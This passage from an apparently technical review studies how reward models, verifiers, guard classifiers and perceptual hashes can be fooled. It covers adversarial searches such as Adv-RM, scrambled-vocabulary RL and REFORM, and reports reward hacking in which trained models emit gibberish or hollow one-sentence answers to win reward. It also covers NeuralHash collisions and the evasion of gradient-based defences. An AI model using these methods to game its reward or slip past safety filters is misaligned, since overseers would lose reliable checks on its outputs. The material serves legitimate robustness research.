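The kind of fault probably matters. Against the 70B model, the attacker put gibberish in the middle of long, otherwise normal answers, where a judge could overlook it. Against Skywork-Gemma, it repeated the prompt, and all three judges rejected nearly every output. Llama 405B and the 70B target also come from the same family of models, so they may miss some of the same faults. Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule, which counted a language model's preference only if it stayed the same when the order of the two answers was reversed. An undecided judge therefore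 lowers the success rate even if it never prefers the bad answer.

No simple correction would make an automatic judge's figures match those from human judges. DeepSeek-R1's labels gave fewer successes than human labels for Adv-RM on the 70B model, but almost three times as many for word substitution on Skywork-Gemma. In a collision search, people should label at least a sample of the outputs for each kind of fault, because a judge that works well on one kind may fail on another.

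Even human rankings don't show whether the worse answer is disallowed. For example, the attacker used against Nemotron 340B wrote answers without punctuation, and many people would still accept such answers if they were correct.

### Two rounds of adversarial training

Bukharin and colleagues then used the attacker's outputs to repair their own reward models. In each round, they added about 1,000 comparisons to the training data, each labeling an above-average ordinary answer as preferred over an attack, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, Adv-RM no longer found successful attacks.

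A language model trained with the repaired reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on a standard benchmark also rose slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. The process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more attacks made the resulting language models worse. The team attributes this to the attacks being too similar to one another.

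Adv-RM failed after two rounds, but this is weak evidence that no collisions remain. The attacker gets little reward for an output that both reward models overrate, so the search misses errors they share. Disagreement with the second model is also a poor measure of small differences in quality. Its correlation with the judge's score was −0.70 on the attacker's outputs but only −0.05 on ordinary answers. A different search might still succeed, as masked-model swaps did against the reward model that Tamber and colleagues hardened against gradient swaps.

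### Searching through a scrambled vocabulary

An attacker that begins as an ordinary language model writes mostly readable text, which limits what it can find. Zhang and colleagues removed this limit by changing the attacker's text before the reward model sees it. Their search repeats four steps:

1. The attacker writes an answer, which the computer stores as a list of token numbers.
2. A fixed mapping replaces each token number with another.
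3. The reward model's tokenizer turns the new numbers into text, and the reward model scores that text as an answer to the original prompt.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the attacker so that it writes high-scoring token sequences more often.

At first, the attacker writes normal sentences and the reward model receives gibberish. Because the mapping from the attacker's words to the reward model's input never changes, training can discover which words produce high-scoring fragments. The team set the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model to zero, so the attacker could also stop writing natural language.

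The team tried two mappings. The "identity" mapping replaces each token with the one that has the same number in another model's vocabulary. The other shuffles the vocabulary at random. The table gives the mean reward from two Skywork reward models and, in brackets, the share of responses that outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
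|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1.0%) |
| Attacker, identity mapping | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
| Attacker, random shuffle | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |

The low scores for random tokens rule out the explanation that these models reward anything unfamiliar. Before training, the shuffled outputs scored even lower, with a mean of −18.15 on the Llama-based model. Reinforcement learning raised that mean by about 62 points. These outputs are also easier to judge than Adv-RM's, because a string of unrelated fragments clearly fails to answer the question.

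Removing unusual tokens before scoring would probably not be enough to fix the problem. A sample output from the identity mapping does repeat the name of one reserved token many times, probably because the mapping sends every token ID too large for the Llama vocabulary to the last valid ID. But the random shuffle, which leaves special tokens in place, scored even higher.

These results are inversions, in which the attacker's outputs score higher than good answers, rather than exact collisions. To search for collisions, one could reward the attacker for coming close to an acceptable answer's score and leave the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

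The effect of length suggests another way to look for near collisions. For the identity mapping on the Llama-based model, the team cut the outputs short at intervals of 256 tokens and scored each truncated output. The average score rose from about +7 at 1,792 tokens to above +30 at the full 2,048, passing GPT-5's +17.48 somewhere in between. Scoring the outputs at every length in that range would be a quick way to search, although the score of any one output might jump past its target.

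Shorter gibberish might still score well. Training rewarded only complete responses of up to 2,048 tokens, so the attacker was not trained to make the first 1,000 tokens score well on their own. A search with a lower length limit might find different strings.

### Good answers with low scores

A bad answer can get the same score as a good one because the bad one scores too high or the good one scores too low. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) search for both errors with a method called REFORM. REFORM steers a language model as it generates text, so the search itself needs no reinforcement learning.

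To find good answers with low scores, the program starts with a language model trained to write answers that people prefer. At each position, it tries adding each of the model's five most likely next tokens to the text so far. It chooses one that gives a low reward, with an extra term to keep the text fluent. Restricting the choice to likely tokens is meant to keep the answer good while its score falls. To find bad answers with high scores, the program steers a model trained on reversed preferences towards high rewards.

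Scores of unfinished text are unreliable, so Pathmanathan and Huang count a success only if the complete good answer scores below the original bad answer or the complete bad answer scores above the original good one.

In one example, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The reward model gave 3.23 to a response suggesting glitter or confetti, 0.73 to one suggesting dirt, cat litter or crushed vitamins, and −3.56 to a polite but misspelt refusal produced by REFORM. The last two are in the wrong order if the standard is harmlessness, but a refusal of a harmless request may deserve a low score if the standard is helpfulness.

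Random edits and prompts based on known features of good answers also found bad answers with high scores, but rarely found good answers with low scores. REFORM found both. Widening the choice from five tokens to ten or more produced more bad answers with high scores, but made the text less readable.

Policy optimisation moves towards bad answers with high scores, so these faults may eventually become visible. Good answers with low scores stop appearing as optimisation moves away from them, so a search for such answers can find faults that nobody would notice by reading the trained model's outputs.

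Pathmanathan and Huang retrained the reward model with variants of the 5% of training examples on which it had been most confidently correct. The new model was more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling on average. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other.

### Whether training ever reaches gibberish

Pathmanathan and Huang also argue that if the starting model doesn't write garbled text, the usual penalty for drifting from that model keeps training away from such text, even if the reward model overrates it. This objection applies to most of these searches.

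Arithmetic supports them for the most extreme outputs. If the starting model gave each token a probability of one in a million, it would write a particular 2,048-token string of gibberish with a probability of 10⁻¹²²⁸⁸. Even for the best possible policy, a reward lead of 26.3 points (+43.78 against +17.48) would outweigh that improbability only if the penalty's strength β were below about 0.0009.

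The penalty is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is than the old one to write a given output, averaged over the new model's outputs. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that whether the penalty works depends on how common very large reward errors are. If errors become rare fast enough as they get larger (a light tail), a suitable penalty lets true quality improve. If large errors are more common than that (a heavy tail), the new model can earn an arbitrarily high reward without being any better than the old one.

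The reason is that the penalty grows only with the logarithm of an output's rarity. Suppose the starting model produces useless outputs with a reward of at least M with probability 1/M², a heavy tail. For M = 1,000,000, that is one in a trillion. A policy that writes such outputs once in 1,000 answers, and otherwise gives ordinary answers, gains at least 1,000 points of average reward, but its KL divergence is only about 0.02.

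Kwa and colleagues used a discrete search to measure the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. This is reassuring for those models, but future ones may differ. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that recent large training runs have succeeded without the penalty, but the example it describes used rule-based rewards, which are harder to fool than a learned model. It calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because the penalty limits the damage without fixing the faulty reward.

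Reinforcement learning has produced gibberish even when researchers were not looking for it. The clearest cases involve verifiers, models that decide whether an answer is correct, often by comparing it with a reference solution. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), a language model trained on mathematics problems learned to satisfy a fine-tuned verifier with a single symbol or long meaningless text, and its accuracy then collapsed. The same training remained stable with the verifier before fine-tuning and with a rule-based verifier.

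*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a similar collapse. A 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 30,000 questions with a 72-billion-parameter judge, stopped answering and wrote generic text without content. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to put increasingly complex code-like strings into its actions, which led the judge to accept failed tasks. Adding a check on output style stopped this.

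These cases show that gibberish can arise, but not that it is likely in every run. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews mixed results, and one of its examples suggests that early exposure to exploits matters. In that example, six models first learned from written solutions, 1.2% of which exploited the grader. Two of the models, both from the Qwen family, began to exploit it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. The other four did so rarely or never.

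An exploit spreads only if the model writes it and the grader accepts it often enough. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) designs its experiment to meet both conditions. The model learns to write a certain kind of exploit about 4% of the time, and the grader must accept at least one such string about 10% of the time, which together give about one rewarded exploit per training step. The model would never write gibberish with a probability of 10⁻¹²²⁸⁸ often enough for it to spread, but it might write a single symbol or an empty phrase often enough.

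### Over-optimisation with readable text

Reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better, usually needs no gibberish. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how reward hacking develops in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. As they optimised answers for a smaller model's reward, the gold score first rose and then fell.

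With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas described the gold score well:

- best-of-N sampling: d(α − γd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − γ log d)

The constants α and γ depend on the reward model, and γ controls the decline. For example, if α = 1 and γ = 0.2, the first formula peaks at d = 2.5, or a KL divergence of 6.25. Best-of-N sampling has a KL divergence of log N − (N − 1)/N, so the peak comes at about 1,400 samples. With more samples than that, the chosen answer gets worse on average.

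Best-of-N sampling can raise the probability of any output by at most a factor of N. Even 60,000 samples, the largest number Gao and colleagues used, would almost never produce an output with a probability of 10⁻²⁴⁰. The harmful inversions in a best-of-N test must therefore be among texts that the language model already writes fairly often.

They also tested the KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The penalty acted much like stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, and the penalty did not improve the score at any given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

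Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same pattern on problems with known answers, where the class labels are reliable. On school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Accuracy can fall this way only if wrong answers score higher than right ones, so a few hundred ordinary samples were enough to find many inversions.

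Longer training can also spread one rewarded habit to most outputs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model trained to write stories. Its reward kept rising, but its score on a separate writing benchmark peaked at 58.9 and ended at 54.8. By the end of training, almost every story contained the word "galactic". In a second experiment, on clinical counselling, about 60% of replies eventually began with "Okay".

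OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a similar problem in a commercial system, tracing its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward signal used in training. According to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*, the signal gave higher scores to answers that mentioned such creatures than to otherwise similar answers. The habit spread beyond the "Nerdy" personality, which OpenAI retired in March 2026. Mentioning goblins is usually harmless, so this is weak evidence of collisions between allowed and disallowed outputs, but it shows that developers of widely used models can miss a simple fault in a reward until it affects what users read.

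### Current attempts to limit reward hacking

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the improvement in true quality is at most

σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ),

where σ is the spread in quality between responses, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 0.001 and 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 6.4 and the improvement is at most 3.6σ. Doubling the data raises these figures only to 7.1 and 3.8σ. A larger K would bring no further benefit and would give the policy more room to exploit errors. In experiments with a large reward model as the judge, a formula of this shape fitted the results closely.

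Another approach lowers the reward where the reward model is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a single score doesn't show how certain the model is. They propose predicting a range of possible rewards and combining them as −β log E[exp(−r/β)], where E is the average over that range. If two equally likely rewards are +10 and −10, and β = 1, the combined reward is −9.3, close to the worse of the two. This penalises outputs on which reward models disagree, which are the kind Adv-RM looks for. Like Adv-RM, it misses outputs that every model scores too highly, so these keep their high reward.

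Yu and colleagues estimate uncertainty by training a small network to predict the reward model's hidden state on typical answers. A large prediction error indicates an unusual answer, and the method subtracts that error from the reward. On the mathematics problems, this raised accuracy at 512 samples from 71.5% to 81.1%. On the difficult reasoning tasks, the combined score reached 11.0%, but choosing the most typical answer without the reward reached 22.1%, so including the reward made the choice worse.

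A stronger judge may also help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), language models trained with ordinary judges showed severe reward hacking. Those trained with judges that reason before scoring also scored well with a larger judge, and these scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. The faster rise could come from better answers or from a trick that fools both judges, and distinguishing the two requires a reliable check outside those judges.

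Baldo and colleagues instead look for new exploits during training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent outputs and describes any bad habit that the reward seems to encourage. A judge then subtracts 0.5 from an output's reward for each listed habit it contains. With this method, the story writer ended at 60.5 on the benchmark instead of 54.8.

Baldo and colleagues also used the habits they had found to try to repair the counselling reward model. They added about 15,000 corrective comparisons to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model. Its accuracy was almost unchanged (78.6% against 78.5%), and the language model hacked it again, mostly through different habits. Bukharin and colleagues' attack had stopped working after only about 2,000 added comparisons, but they were testing whether one kind of attacker still succeeded, while in Baldo and colleagues' test the language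 model could exploit any fault it found during ordinary training.

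## Collisions observed in safety classifiers built for real use

Most of the searches described so far ran on scorers that researchers had trained or downloaded for an experiment. Companies rarely publish the scorers they use to protect their own products, so outsiders can seldom search them for collisions. The best-documented exception is NeuralHash, an Apple program that compares photos.

### How Apple planned to match photos

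A perceptual hash function turns an image into a string of bits, called its hash. Copies of one picture should get the same or nearly the same hash, even after someone resizes or compresses them. NeuralHash uses a neural network to turn each photo into a 96-bit hash.

In August 2021, Apple announced that it would use NeuralHash to look for known images of child sexual abuse in iCloud Photos. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) says that child safety organisations would supply hashes of images they had already identified, and a user's device would compare the hash of each uploaded photo with these. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple's servers could decrypt low-resolution copies of the matching photos. Apple's staff would review these copies before reporting anyone.

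A hash is not a grade, because no hash is better than another, but the proof about exact collisions applies to hashes too.

### Unrelated images with equal hashes

On 18 August 2021, a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar published a working copy of NeuralHash extracted from Apple's software. Hours later, another user claimed to have made two different images with the same hash, according to a Motherboard report quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021). With an ideal 96-bit hash, finding a match by hashing random images would take about 2⁴⁸ (280 trillion) images. Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* explains that a deliberate search is much faster because similar images have similar hashes, so an optimiser can approach a target hash in small steps.

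In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe later work by Struppek and colleagues, who changed images imperceptibly to give them the hash of a different image. Struppek's team also tried to guess what kind of thing an image showed from its hash alone, and were right up to 52% of the time in some categories. Images of similar subjects therefore seem to have related hashes, which would make accidental matches between them more likely.

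The first public NeuralHash collisions paired harmless images with each other. To make an innocent photo match Apple's database, someone would have needed a hash from that database, which Apple kept secret. The collisions proved that NeuralHash could give unrelated images the same hash, but not that Apple's whole system would flag an innocent person.

### Matches that nobody engineered

Roboflow (2021), a computer-vision company, looked for photos in ImageNet that already shared a hash. It hashed 1,431,168 images, which form about 1.02 trillion pairs. (The company's figure of 2 trillion counts each pair twice.) Besides exact duplicates, the search found 595 collisions. Nearly all were between altered copies of the same picture, which a perceptual hash is supposed to match. Two were between unrelated images, one pairing a nail with a snow ski and the other a hatchet with a nematode.

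An ideal 96-bit hash would produce only about 10⁻¹⁷ collisions on average in that many pairs, compared with the two found here. On these photos, NeuralHash produced collisions at the rate expected of an ideal hash of about 39 bits.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran a similar test on 202,599 photos of celebrities' faces and the same number of photos without people. They also tested PhotoDNA, a Microsoft hash that more than 150 organisations use to find abuse images. PhotoDNA treats two images as a match if the distance between their hashes is within a tolerance, so its false matches are near collisions. Microsoft hasn't published the tolerance, so Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used two values from earlier research, 150 and 175.

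| Hash and photos | Pairs compared | Unrelated matches | Rate per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, ImageNet | 1.02 trillion | 2 | 1 in 512 billion |
| NeuralHash, no people | 20.5 billion | 0 | none found |
| NeuralHash, faces | 20.5 billion | 12 | 1 in 1.7 billion |
| PhotoDNA, faces, tolerance 150 | 20.5 billion | 1 | 1 in 20.5 billion |
| PhotoDNA, faces, tolerance 175 | 20.5 billion | 32 | 1 in 640 million |

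The lack of collisions among photos without people is consistent with Roboflow's result, since at the ImageNet rate, 20.5 billion pairs would contain an average of 0.04 unrelated matches. Faces collided about 300 times as often as ImageNet photos, probably because portraits look alike. Heavy blurring raised the number of face collisions from 12 to 270. A developer who measures errors on varied photos can therefore badly underestimate the error rate on a narrow subject.

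It is harder to say whether PhotoDNA's error rate is higher than the official figure. The European Commission has quoted a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel conclude that the true rate is many orders of magnitude higher, but they count the share of images that match any other image in the set, which grows with the size of the set. At a tolerance of 150, the rate per pair of images is within a factor of three of the official figure, although it rests on a single match. The 2019 testimony behind the official figure doesn't include a derivation, so it's unclear which of the two rates is comparable to it.

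### Apple's reply

MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports Apple's response to the first collision. Apple said the published code was a generic version, not the final one. It also pointed to the 30-match threshold and a second, private algorithm that would check the matches on its servers. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too.

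The threshold protects well against false matches that occur independently. Apple found 3 false matches when it compared 100 million ordinary photos with the real database, but it assumed a much higher rate of one in a million when it chose the threshold. At that rate, a library of 100,000 photos would contain 0.1 false matches on average, and the chance of 30 or more would be about 3 × 10⁻⁶³. Even if the rate were ten times higher, the chance would be about 10⁻³³.

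These figures depend on the matches being independent, and matches within one photo library often aren't. A parent may take 30 nearly identical shots of one scene. NeuralHash is meant to give such shots similar hashes, so if one matches the database by accident, many of the others may too. The calculation also doesn't cover someone who makes 30 colliding images on purpose, which is why Apple added the second hash.

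### When a second scorer removes a collision

A rule that sees two scores, s₁ and s₂, is forced into an error only by a pair of outputs that ties on both. For a random pair from different classes, the probability of this is

P(both tie) = P(s₁ ties) × P(s₂ ties, given that s₁ ties).

If two hashes each had NeuralHash's ImageNet rate and their ties were independent, a pair would tie on both about once in 2.6 × 10²³ comparisons. At the other extreme, every pair that ties on the first hash also ties on the second, so the second hash achieves nothing. Educated Guesswork gives an example of this in which the second hash is computed from the first by a cryptographic function, even though the two hashes of any image look completely different.

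Apple's second hash probably lay between these extremes. Educated Guesswork suspected that it had a similar structure to NeuralHash but used different features, and suggested that Apple publish statistics on how far the two overlapped. Dwyer (2021), in *Mitigating the Collision of Apple's CSAM NeuralHash*, tried CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to text, as a stand-in for the second check. CLIP told apart images that shared a NeuralHash. This result is encouraging but limited, because those images were optimised only against NeuralHash. A searcher with access to both scorers can optimise against both at once, and might find images that fool both even if the scorers' errors are independent on ordinary photos.

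Human reviewers were the most independent check in Apple's plan, because a person would not mistake a picture of a nail for an abuse image. Nicholas Weaver, another researcher quoted by MacRumors, thought colliding images could do little more than annoy Apple's review team. The weakness of human review is that people can check only a limited number of images.

Requiring two scorers to agree reduces false alarms but not misses. Apple planned to act only if both hashes matched, which protects innocent users but can't catch an abuse image that NeuralHash has missed. An operator who wants to stop harmful text would instead block an output if either of two classifiers flags it. Suppose each classifier misses 20% of harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the pair misses only 4% but wrongly blocks 9.75%. If they miss the same harmful outputs, the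 pair still misses 20%, and the second classifier may add only false alarms.

### What became of the plan

Apple cancelled the plan in December 2022. Critics had objected to scanning private photos at all, so the collisions were only part of the case against it. NeuralHash remained on Apple's devices, and Apple has not said what it is for. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that Apple had updated the NeuralHash files on Macs around the end of 2023. The new version also produced 12 collisions on the unblurred faces. When the researchers reported their findings, Apple reproduced all of them and said it was looking into solutions.

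### A classifier that rejected correct trivia answers

Classifiers for language-model outputs also make mistakes on ordinary text. HarmBench is a benchmark for attacks on language models, and its classifier decides whether an attack has produced a harmful answer. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) used this classifier as an output filter while Llama-2-chat answered 300 reading-comprehension questions. The filter rejected 64.3% of the answers, and the model's F1 score fell from 51.7 to 16.8. One rejected answer was "Switzerland and the Netherlands", in reply to a question about where Huguenot emigrants first went.

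These errors are exact collisions for an operator who sees only the classifier's label. There are only two labels, so a harmless answer marked "harmful" gets the same label as every harmful answer the classifier catches. Kim and colleagues don't report the underlying probabilities, which might still have separated some of these answers.

The classifier was trained on GPT-4's verdicts on adversarial attacks, so short factual answers were probably unlike anything in its training data. Perspective API, an older tool that scores toxicity, left the F1 score unchanged on the same task. The HarmBench result is therefore better evidence about using a classifier outside its intended setting than about output filters in general.

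### Missed harm in current guard models

Guard models are safety classifiers that developers release for screening conversations with language models. *RealGuard* (2026) compares several on five benchmarks of harmful and harmless answers. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 52.5% of the harmful answers, Llama Guard 3 caught 53.6%, and WildGuard, another open model, caught 72.3%. Results also varied widely between benchmarks, with Llama Guard 4 getting an F1 score of 89.0 on one and 43.7 on another. Each benchmark defines harm differently, so Meta's policy may allow some of the answers that Llama Guard was counted as missing.

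Answers seem to be harder to judge than prompts. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that a guard for prompts wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. On all three of its benchmarks that label both prompts and answers, a model of the same size did worse on the answers.

If the guard compares one score with one cut-off, error rates like these imply many inversions, because every harmless text it wrongly flags scores as less safe than every harmful text it misses. At the rates for prompts, a test with 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful texts would produce 43 false alarms and 95 misses, and therefore 43 × 95 = 4,085 inversions. Some of these may come from wrong labels, but finding the rest requires no optimisation.

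Moving the cut-off helps only if the scores are spread out, and they often aren't. Ball and Haupt found that, before they fine-tuned their language models, between 80% and 93% of Llama Guard 2's scores on answers to adversarial prompts were below 0.1 or above 0.9. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of scores were at zero or one for a guard that reasons about images and text before classifying them. When the researchers limited false alarms to 1% of harmless content, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful content that it catches.

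Ties can cause such a loss. Suppose 80% of harmful texts and 10% of harmless texts get an unsafe score of exactly 1. No cut-off can separate them, so to bring false alarms down to 1%, the operator would have to flag a random tenth of the texts that score 1, which would catch only 8% of all harmful texts. The same project tested a guard that labels texts without reasoning first. Its scores were smoother and tracked its accuracy well, so an operator could adjust the cut-off.

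A guard can also rank most texts well and still make confident mistakes. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures how often guards are wrong with a confidence above 90%. Qwen3Guard was among the best at ranking texts, but it made considerably more of these errors than the project's own model. When a guard confidently labels a harmful text as safe, that text gets a score like an ordinary harmless answer's, so an operator can't catch it with a stricter cut-off without also blocking many harmless answers.

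### Errors that produce no complaint

People wrongly flagged by a working system can object, so the operator learns about some false alarms. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite Meta's report that its detection of abuse images had a 0.12% false-positive rate after appeals in 2024. The true rate may be higher if some people never appealed. When a harmful output passes a filter, usually no one complains, because the person who asked for it got what they wanted.

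Benchmarks avoid this problem by labelling texts in advance, but they can reveal errors only on the texts they contain.

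## What failed searches have and have not ruled out

A search can reach texts that no benchmark contains, but it may also find nothing. *Reward Under Attack* illustrates how little a failed search can mean, because it reports several searches on three related process reward models for mathematics, two from the Skywork family and one from the Qwen family.

The team took eight flawed solutions to competition problems and used gradients to choose tokens that would raise their average reward when added to all eight. The table gives the highest average reward the search reached, on a scale from 0 to 1.

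| Scorer | No added tokens | 1 token | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.289 | 0.576 | 0.954 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.222 | 0.352 | 0.346 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.355 | 0.354 | 0.437 |

The search quadrupled the reward from Skywork-1.5B, barely changed the reward from Skywork-7B and lowered the reward from Qwen-7B. The team concludes that Qwen-7B resists this kind of optimisation because of how it combines step scores. Skywork's reward for a solution is the score of the last step, while Qwen's is the lowest score of any step, so one low-scoring step keeps the Qwen reward low.

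That explanation is plausible, but the search may also have been weak. A search for high rewards should usually find harmless filler that leaves the reward near 0.658, but this one ended far below that. With eight solutions and one random seed, the small differences for Skywork-7B may be noise.

The team then used reinforcement learning to train a small language model against two of the scorers. With Skywork-1.5B, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while the share of correct answers peaked at 3–4%. Part of the gain came from wording alone. On new problems, training raised the reward from 0.246 to 0.641. Rephrasing the solutions without changing the mathematics lowered it to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain.

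With Qwen-7B, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with only a one-sentence statement that it would solve the problem step by step. The sentence contains no mistake, so its only step gets a perfect score. If the judge requires an actual solution, this is a disallowed output with the highest possible reward.

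The gradient search had to leave the flawed solution in place, so it could not have found that sentence. Its failure on Qwen-7B therefore gave little information about other kinds of output.

Skywork-7B appears to resist attack, but the only evidence is the gradient search, since the team did not train a language model against it. It looked less robust in a simpler test. When GPT-4o inserted false assumptions into solutions, Skywork-7B's reward fell by an average of only 0.15, compared with 0.78 for Qwen-7B. Some of the solutions already contained errors, which limited how far their rewards could fall.

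### Why searches miss collisions that exist

The longest record of failed searches that proved misleading comes from image classifiers. Researchers repeatedly proposed defences against small malicious changes to an image and reported that searches for such changes had failed, and then someone else found a search that worked. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at a single conference. Seven relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that the defence made the gradient useless for guiding a search without removing the classifier's errors.

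Some of these defences contained a step with no usable gradient. Others added randomness, or chained together so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues found a way around each problem. When a step had no usable gradient, they ran it normally but used a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. When a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and the other partly.

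A gradient search can stall on a safety classifier that has no deliberate defence. If p is the classifier's probability of "unsafe", the slope of p with respect to the log-odds is p(1 − p). This slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.000006 when the log-odds are 12, so a search that follows the probability's gradient hardly moves. A search that uses the raw logits avoids this problem.

Even with a good gradient, a search can stop at a local optimum, a text that no single change improves, so its starting point matters a great deal. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition to find trigger phrases that make a language model produce particular outputs. One team found that its search converged much faster when it started from a known trigger for a different output, even when the two had nothing obvious in common.

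A search's budget and settings can matter just as much. In the same competition, the public version of Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored 0.068 out of 1 for producing the target outputs, while the winning team's version scored 0.987. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) traced the apparent strength of one image classifier's defence to a coding mistake and a search of only 20 steps. Fixing the mistake and allowing 75 steps reduced the classifier's accuracy under attack from 60.15% to 1% or less.

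A search may also explore too narrow a set of outputs. The gradient search on Qwen-7B did, as did the synonym swaps that failed where Adv-RM succeeded.

A search can fail because it has the wrong objective. Zimmermann and colleagues examined a defence that added a detector to reject suspicious images. The original search targeted only the classifier, so the detector could catch its results. A search that targeted both cut the accuracy from 99% to below 12%. In another case, the search was set up to change the classifier's prediction even when that prediction was already wrong, so it sometimes corrected mistakes.

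Finally, the problem may be too hard for any practical search. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved this for a class of networks whose first layer compresses whole-number inputs with a fixed random matrix. The builder of such a network can hide a vector z in the matrix so that every input x gets almost the same output as x + z. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find a comparable pair without knowing z, even given all the weights. The overlap gap rules out only online algorithms.

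In one small experiment, Bogdanov and colleagues used a matrix that turns 100 numbers into 10. An output of length zero would be an exact collision. The hidden vector gave a length of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best of three search algorithms got down only to 0.03. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary scorers, because it requires the later layers to keep different inputs apart, and a scorer's last layer reduces thousands of numbers to one.

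### Signs of a weak search

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that a gradient search is failing for reasons of its own:

- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- A search without access to gradients works better than one with access.
- The search sometimes fails even when it may change the input without limit.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search misses.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.

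Tamber and colleagues' tests of reward models showed the second sign, since masked-model swaps beat gradient-guided ones.

A search can be weak even when none of the five signs appears. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although some obfuscated gradients show none of the signs. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating the Evaluators* that they still found unverified code and unequal computing budgets in published tests. They built a benchmark that ranks search programs by how close each comes to the best known result.

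The more general remedy is *adaptive* evaluation, in which the searcher studies the defence and designs a search for it. The old pattern has continued with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although attack success rates had been near zero in most of the defences' original evaluations.

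### How much a failed search should change one's mind

Let p be the probability, before the search, that a collision exists within the limits set for it, such as a maximum length and a tolerance. Let w be the *search power*, the probability that the search finds a collision if one exists. If careful labelling excludes false collisions, Bayes' rule gives

P(a collision exists | the search failed) = p(1 − w) / ( p(1 − w) + 1 − p ).

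If p is 95% and w is 30%, the formula gives 0.665 / 0.715, or 93%, so the failed search barely lowers the probability. If w is 99%, it gives 0.0095 / 0.0595, or about 16%. The table shows the remaining probability for other starting values.

| Probability before the search | Power 30% | Power 90% | Power 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 9% | 1% |
| 95% | 93% | 66% | 16% |
| 99% | 99% | 91% | 50% |

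If searches are independent, each failure multiplies the odds that a collision exists by 1 − w, where w is the search's power. Seventeen failures at 30% power would then lower the probability that a collision exists from 95% to about 4%. But runs of the same program tend to miss the same collisions. Suppose that, if a collision exists, there is a 50% chance that the program can reach it, and that each run then finds it 60% of the time. One run has a power of 30%, but even an unlimited number of runs has a power of only 50%, which leaves the probability at 90%. Adding a different kind of search would help more than repeating the first.

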